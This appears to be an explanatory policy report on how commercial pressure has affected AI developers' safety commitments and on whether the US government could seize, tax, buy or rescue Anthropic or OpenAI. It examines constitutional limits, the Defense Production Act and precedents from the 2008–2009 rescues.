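Competition has already led AI developers to change their written safety rules. In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped the promise in February 2026, nine months before it listed. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". In 2025 OpenAI had given itself permission to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

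Both companies faced pressure from private investors who wanted growth, as well as from rivals. But Kaplan's explanation would make sense even for a developer with no investors. A charity that believed its careful work made AI safer would also worry about losing its place at the frontier to a less careful developer.

Customers' preferences also affect whether competition makes a company more or less careful. Gadinis contrasts Anthropic with xAI, which relies heavily on advertising inside conversations with its chatbot. Advertisers need people to keep talking, and a chatbot with fewer limits may hold users' attention longer. A bank choosing software would rather have a predictable model. Two developers whose shareholders push equally hard for profit could therefore face opposite pressures on safety.

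People who have left AI developers often blame commercial pressure for weakening safety. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic, a competitor. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and doubted that specially designed company structures would be enough to change this.

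In the best-known resignations of autumn 2026, employees were less specific about money. Jacob Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, and David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). People who resign in protest are not typical employees and may not know everything that went into a decision. But some gave up valuable shares or future pay, which makes their complaints harder to dismiss.

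All of these people except the Google DeepMind staff worked or had worked for private companies, so their complaints cannot show what difference a stock market listing makes. Zoë Hitzig explained most precisely how a need for money can weaken a promise. She resigned as a researcher at OpenAI in February 2026, when it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and gave her reasons in the *New York Times* essay *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit.* She expected the first advertisements to follow the company's rules, but worried that once OpenAI depended on the income, it would have a strong reason to break those rules.

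## Whether a government could take over a developer, and at what price

A government that distrusts a developer's owners could try to replace them. In the United States, taking over a financially healthy developer without its consent would require a new law and probably more than a trillion dollars. A failing developer might give up control in return for a loan, as several large companies did in 2008 and 2009, and its shareholders could end up with almost nothing.

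### What the Constitution demands

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use only if it pays "just compensation". Courts interpret "public use" broadly, so taking an AI developer for national security would almost certainly qualify, and most of the argument would be about the price.

Justia's *Just Compensation* explains that the owner is entitled to market value, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. According to the National Academies, courts use the value on the day of the taking and don't make the government pay for every loss the owner suffers. Timing matters a lot for a company like Anthropic, which was worth $2.01 trillion when its shares began trading on 19 November and about $1.75 trillion when the market closed, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A government that took the company at the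 opening price would have owed about $260 billion more than at the closing price.

A stock market listing makes it harder for the government to take a developer cheaply. Investors trade Anthropic's shares at these prices every day, which is very good evidence of what a willing buyer would pay. Courts exclude an owner's "speculative schemes" when they calculate compensation, so officials could still argue that the prices are mostly hope. OpenAI's shares have no public price, and its investors have been arguing about its value for months, so a court would have more room to choose a lower figure.

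The government couldn't easily lower the price by announcing a seizure and waiting for the shares to collapse, because courts usually ignore a fall in value that the planned taking itself caused. Losses from ordinary regulation are treated differently. Anthropic lost sales because of the export controls of June 2026, but its owners probably gained no right to compensation.

### Why a president could not do it alone

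In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike, so President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that only Congress could authorise such a seizure. Truman returned the mills, and the strike went ahead.

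Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, reprinted by Open Casebook. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and "at its lowest ebb" when the president defies what Congress wants.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally let presidents requisition "materials, property, and facilities" for national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act*. Truman's lawyers did not rely on this power in the steel case because they thought it was too slow. The power expired on 30 June 1953, as Levin (2025) told a House of Representatives committee, and Congress has not restored it. A president who seized Anthropic today would be claiming a power that Congress gave and then let lapse, which would put the seizure close to Jackson's weakest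 category.

The rest of the Act still gives the president considerable power over what a company does. The most established part lets the government have its orders filled before those of other customers. If the Pentagon needed a fifth of Anthropic's computing capacity for six months, it could make other customers wait, but it would have to pay for what it used and would own none of the company. The Act also lets the president force a company to accept a contract, or control how the company distributes its products. The government used this power over distribution in the Korean War to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. Officials have rarely used it since, so nobody knows its limits.

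Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands the government might have made when it threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026. The first was for the existing Claude model without contractual limits on its use. The government could argue that this was the same product on new terms, while Anthropic could reply that it had never sold such a product. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording slightly favours the government. The second was for Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards. The retrained model would look much more like a new product, which the Act does not clearly let the government order. Such an order might also violate the First Amendment by making Anthropic express values it rejects. *Lawfare* reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat, and no court has ruled on either question.

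These powers may also expire soon. They were due to lapse at the end of September 2026, but a temporary budget measure extended them to 11 December, according to ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. The measure became law in early September. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the Act for five years but let presidents give their orders priority only in a declared emergency or disaster. The bill would also give officials more money for loans and purchases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

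The government could take over a healthy developer only if Congress authorised the seizure and provided the money. The Cairo Review mentions a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" if superintelligence arrives. The article treats the bill as an early sign of contingency planning.

### Whether half the shares could be a tax

Senator Sanders's bill would avoid compensation by calling its transfer of shares a tax, since governments do not compensate people for the taxes they pay. The bill's cost therefore depends heavily on whether judges agree that the transfer is a tax.

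Two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, developed the idea before Sanders adopted it. *Sharing the Algorithm* argues that the Constitution gives Congress very broad power to tax and does not require people to pay in cash. The professors' favourite precedent is a Maryland tax that oyster packers had to pay partly in empty shells, which the state put back in Chesapeake Bay to help new oysters grow. The Supreme Court upheld the tax in 1929. In a shorter defence of the Sanders bill, published by LPE Project, the professors note that the court treated shells as "ordinary articles of commerce", much like cash.

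The professors also argue that issuing new shares only dilutes the old ones. An investor with ten shares would still have ten after the levy, but they would be worth about half as much.

The law professor Ilya Somin calls Sanders' plan confiscation. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), he notes that the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a landlord accept a cable television box on a small part of a roof. He argues that if calling a seizure a tax were enough to make it lawful, the government could take control of a house and call that a tax payable in land-use rights. He also stresses that Sanders openly wants control of the companies as well as revenue.

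Bearer-Friend and Polcz admit that their hardest problem is "fungibility", which means one unit of something is as good as another. Collecting money from a broad group of people looks like a tax, while seizing a particular building looks like a taking. They think publicly traded shares may count as fungible because investors treat them almost like cash, but no court has decided this. The argument works better for Anthropic than for OpenAI, whose shares do not trade on an exchange. It also works better for ordinary shares than for half of the special votes that Anthropic's founders hold, which nobody can buy on the market. Taking shares or votes could also give the government a say in running the company, unlike the oyster shells that Maryland took from packers.

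Glogower (2024) lists other signs that distinguish a tax from a taking, and the bill has some of each. It looks like a tax because it covers a whole class of companies, but it looks more like a taking because it takes particular property and puts it in a dedicated fund. Glogower also thinks courts should consider how heavy the burden is. The federal estate tax takes 40% of large inheritances, which is close to the bill's 50%, but it applies when someone dies, while the owner of an AI company would pay during their lifetime.

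Opponents can also argue that the levy is a "direct" tax, which the Constitution requires to raise money from each state in proportion to its population. California has about 12% of the population and most of the leading AI developers, so a levy on those developers could not meet this requirement. Excises, which are taxes on activities, are exempt, so Sanders could call his levy an excise. However, Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that economically it would probably look like a property tax, and Sanders described it as a tax on stock, "not on the profits", in remarks quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity*. Glogower favours a narrow reading of the population rule, which would help Sanders, but its scope is unsettled.

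Sanders's lawyers could strengthen the bill by letting companies pay in cash or non-voting shares. The government would then be demanding a sum of money instead of specific property, though most developers would still pay in shares because few could find that much cash. But the fund would lose the votes Sanders wants it to use to slow AI down. If the levy stayed as it is and judges ruled it a taking, the government would have to drop it or pay for the shares. Half of Anthropic at its offering price and half of OpenAI at its latest valuation come to nearly $1.4 trillion. Better Than Random's *Wind of change* estimates that half of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would cost more than $1 trillion, and warns that borrowing so much could raise the interest rates the government pays.

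### What a purchase would cost

The federal government spent about $7 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year. Buying all of Anthropic would cost a large part of that.

| | At the offering price of $83 | At the 3 December price of about $121 |
|---|---|---|
| All the shares | $1.5tn | $2.2tn |
| As a share of a year's federal spending | 21% | 31% |
| Yearly interest if the government borrowed it all at 4.5% | $68bn | $99bn |

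At the offering price, the interest alone would equal four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The owners might also ask for a premium, because private buyers often pay around 30% extra for control of a company. That would add $450 billion to the offering price, though a court might refuse to award it.

The government would also take on about $900 billion of compute commitments. The price wouldn't simply rise to $2.4 trillion, because investors already allow for those bills when they value the shares, and the payments buy computing capacity that can earn money. The government would also get Anthropic's cash, perhaps $200 billion, and if it kept selling Claude, it could pay many of the bills from sales. If it bought the company to stop its work, it would lose those sales and have to pay for capacity it didn't need or negotiate its way out of the contracts.

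Even the yearly bills would be large for a government. Anthropic owes about $70 billion for computing in the first year, more than a third of the $200 billion Congress spends on all research and development.

The government could not save money by quietly buying a majority of the shares on the stock exchange, because the offering put only a small part of the company on the market and public shares can never carry a majority of the votes. To take control, it would need the founders' agreement or a law that overrode their special share.

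### How a developer would run out of options

A developer running out of money would first look for new investors, who would ask for better terms than earlier investors got. Investors have already made OpenAI accept a lower price, but the terms could become much harsher. Suppose an investor puts $20 billion into a struggling developer and gets the right to receive $40 billion before anyone else is paid. If the company later sells for $100 billion, the new investor gets $40 billion and the other shareholders divide the remaining $60 billion.

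The developer would then ask its suppliers to accept lower payments. If it pays a data centre owner $10 billion a year, and the owner could get only $6 billion from another tenant, the owner would be better off accepting $7 billion than letting the developer collapse. But if the owner borrowed to build the data centre and owes its lenders $8 billion a year, a $7 billion contract would leave it short, so the lenders would have to accept less too. A developer's financial trouble could therefore cause losses for banks and bondholders that never lent it anything.

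A cloud company, perhaps Microsoft or Amazon, might then buy the developer. It would get models and researchers at a discount and could cancel the developer's debts to it. Competition regulators would normally be suspicious of such a sale, but they sometimes allow one if the company being bought would otherwise close and no better buyer exists. The cloud company might not need to buy the developer. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection then had to find a new business.

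If nobody wanted the whole company, it could file for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while a judge supervises its debts. Creditors have to stop collecting, and the company can abandon contracts it no longer wants, including compute contracts described in a prospectus as non-cancellable. A supplier could claim damages, but it would have to share the available money with the other unsecured creditors. Shareholders are paid last and usually get nothing.

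The government could step in at any of these stages. It would probably wait until late, because a rescue before private investors had given up would look like a gift to them. By then the company would be cheap, since compensation depends on market value and shares in a company about to go bankrupt are worth very little. If the board agreed to the rescue, the government would also avoid the problem Truman had in the steel case, because it would not be seizing the company.

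Finding the money would be harder. The Defense Production Act allows loans and loan guarantees to companies important for national defence. But its fund can carry over no more than $750 million from year to year, which would cover about six days of OpenAI's adjusted operating losses. The Pentagon has asked Congress for $30.4 billion for 2027, but it wants the money for things like missiles, minerals and chemicals. A large rescue would need its own vote in Congress, as most of the 2008 rescues did.

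### How the state gained control in 2008 and 2009

| | AIG | General Motors | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Insurance | Cars | Buying and guaranteeing mortgages |
| Legal basis | The Federal Reserve's emergency lending power | A bank rescue law, then bankruptcy | A housing law passed six weeks earlier |
| Source of control | A 79.9% stake in return for a loan | About 61% of a new company | A regulator took over the directors' and shareholders' powers |
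| What old shareholders kept | About a fifth of the company | Nothing | Shares without dividends or a real vote |
| Result for the government | Gain of about $23bn | Loss of about $11bn | More in dividends than it had paid in |

AIG had promised to pay banks if certain mortgage investments went bad. When they did, it could not raise the cash it owed. On 16 September 2008 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, offered a loan of up to $85 billion at a high interest rate and demanded 79.9% of the company. The board accepted because the alternative was bankruptcy, and the government replaced the chief executive.

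General Motors got its first government loans in December 2008, after a rescue bill for car companies failed in the Senate. President Bush used money that Congress had approved for financial institutions. The company filed for bankruptcy the following June. Within six weeks, a new company owned mostly by the American government bought its best factories and brands, while the old company kept many of the debts and unwanted plants. The old bondholders received 10% of the new company, and a health fund for retired workers got 17.5%.

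The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac took control of both companies as their conservator, and their shares continued to trade. The Treasury promised to cover their losses in return for preferred shares and the right to buy 79.9% of the ordinary ones for almost nothing. From 2012 it took nearly all their profits, and investors sued. In 2021 the Supreme Court rejected the investors' claim that the regulator had exceeded its powers by agreeing to this. Conservatorship was supposed to be temporary, but both companies were still in it after 17 years.

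The AIG lawsuit is the most useful of these disputes for anyone planning a rescue. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder run by the insurer's former chief executive Hank Greenberg, sued the government for more than $25 billion. In 2015 a judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had been allowed to lend AIG money but not to take its shares. But he awarded Starr nothing, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and the shares would have been worthless. In 2017 an appeals court threw out the finding that the Fed could not take the shares, holding that any such claim belonged to AIG, whose board had decided not to sue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018.

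AIG's shareholders lost most of their company and got no compensation, but no higher court decided whether the Federal Reserve was allowed to take it. A law to rescue an AI developer should therefore explicitly allow the government to demand shares. Congress would have to authorize the rescue, since a 2010 law stopped the Federal Reserve from making emergency loans designed to save a single company.

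The General Motors rescue is probably the best precedent, because bankruptcy would let a new owner keep the AI models and drop unwanted compute contracts. Bankruptcy could also be quick, which matters because the models go out of date within months. But General Motors had factories that were useful to any owner, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity, so a new owner would have far less to buy.

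A conservator could take control even faster, without the government buying any shares. Congress would first have to give a regulator the power to put AI developers into conservatorship. Using that power on a company that was financially healthy but dangerous would again raise the question of whether the Fifth Amendment requires compensation, since shareholders would be losing control of something valuable.

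### The backstop remark

At a *Wall Street Journal* event on 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that the company was looking for a federal "backstop" for its investment in chips, as Better Than Random recounts. A government guarantee would make lenders more willing to finance chips and would lower the interest rate. If a developer could borrow $100 billion at 5% instead of 9%, for example, it would save $4 billion a year. Taxpayers would bear the risk instead of the lenders.

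Friar withdrew the remark within hours. She wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that her choice of word had confused the point. Sam Altman said the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He acknowledged discussing loan guarantees for American chip factories, which would belong to other companies but would help supply OpenAI.

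David Sacks, then still advising President Trump on AI, answered that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He wrote that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models, and that if one failed, others would take its place.

The administration does not appear to have reversed that answer, but its attitude to AI companies has changed. By June 2026 Trump was talking about the public becoming a partner in them. Owning 5% of OpenAI would not commit the government to paying the company's debts, but lenders might reasonably expect more help from a government that owned shares than from one that did not. Friar's remark would be more worrying today than it was in 2025, because OpenAI's projected compute spending has grown since February, its investors have become harder to persuade, and lenders have more reason to want a guarantee.

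### Whether a developer is too important to fail

Schneier and Sanders think OpenAI and Anthropic are "too valuable to let die", even if investors decide that the companies are worth nothing. Sacks replied that customers could go elsewhere. All three treat the developer as a single thing, but very different things could happen to the company, its data centres, its lenders and its models.

Sacks is mostly right about the company itself. Many businesses already use models from several developers, and those that don't could switch within weeks or months. The service would also be unlikely to stop overnight, because computing for customers takes up only a small part of Anthropic's revenue. Even a bankrupt Anthropic could afford to keep its existing models running, but it could not afford to develop the next one or pay for all the computing capacity it had ordered. If it needed cash while a judge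 found a buyer, the government could lend it some without saving the shareholders, as it did for General Motors.

His answer is weaker if several developers fail together. A collapse in demand or a long price war would hurt all of them, and the survivors might not have the money to take over the others' customers. Google would probably survive, but then much of the economy might depend on one American supplier. In that case, the government might have good reason to keep a second developer in business to preserve competition.

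The data centres would still be there after a developer's bankruptcy, and another company could rent them, probably at a lower price. Cheaper computing might help start-ups and universities. But the chips lose value quickly, and half-built sites might never open. People who build data centres would lose their jobs, which is a serious harm, though governments don't usually rescue a company to protect its suppliers' workers.

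The strongest reason for a rescue is to protect lenders. AIG mattered in 2008 mainly because of what it owed to banks. If OpenAI stopped paying, suppliers such as Oracle could struggle to pay their own debts, and frightened lenders might stop financing other companies. Outsiders do not know how large these losses would be or who would bear them, because many of the commitments do not appear as debts on balance sheets. However, the government can protect lending without rescuing OpenAI. The Federal Reserve can still offer emergency loans to a broad group of sound borrowers, which would cost less than funding a developer's research indefinitely.

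Opponents of a rescue also worry that it would lead lenders to expect the government to save large developers. Lenders would then lend at lower rates and ask fewer questions, developers would sign larger contracts, and the next failure would be more expensive. This is a good reason for the government to refuse a backstop in advance, but lenders may not believe the refusal, because officials have promised not to rescue companies before and then changed their minds in a crisis.

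The models need a different kind of protection because their weights, the numbers that make them work, are files that anyone with a copy can run. A bankruptcy judge's main job is to get creditors a good price, not to decide who can safely own a system that finds security flaws. The government can block a sale to a foreign buyer on national security grounds, but it might also need to pay for guards and security engineers while the company is short of money, since a developer that has stopped paying its security team is more dangerous than one that is only unprofitable. Taking custody of the weights for a few months would cost much less than buying the company, and Congress could arrange for it before any developer is in trouble.

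### What would be left if the staff went

A government can buy a company's shares and contracts, but it cannot make the employees stay. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour, and California law generally lets people leave for a competitor. If Anthropic's researchers left after a takeover, the state would be left with the company's model weights, code, customer contracts, cash, compute commitments and offices.

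Suppose the government had paid $1.5 trillion and the remaining staff could not produce a competitive new model. If revenue started at $68 billion a year and halved every year as customers moved to better models, total sales from then on would be about $136 billion. Adding $200 billion of cash gives $336 billion, less than a quarter of the purchase price, before subtracting computing costs. The government would also still owe suppliers for data centres meant to train new models, even though the people who could design those models had left.

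Paying a fair price could even encourage employees to leave. An employee with $3 million of Anthropic shares has a reason to stay and make them worth more. After a purchase, that employee would have $3 million in cash, without that reason to stay. Companies that buy start-ups often face this problem, and they pay part of the price over several years to people who stay. The US government could do the same, but Congress would have to agree to pay public employees millions of dollars each.

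AIG shows how difficult that can be. In March 2009, when the government owned most of the company, AIG paid about $165 million in bonuses to keep staff in the division whose bets had ruined it. Managers argued that only they understood the remaining contracts. The public was furious, and the House of Representatives voted within days to tax such bonuses at 90%. The Senate never passed the bill, but some employees gave the money back and others resigned. AIG needed its staff only to wind down old contracts, whereas a state-owned AI developer would need its researchers to build the next model while private rivals tried to hire them.
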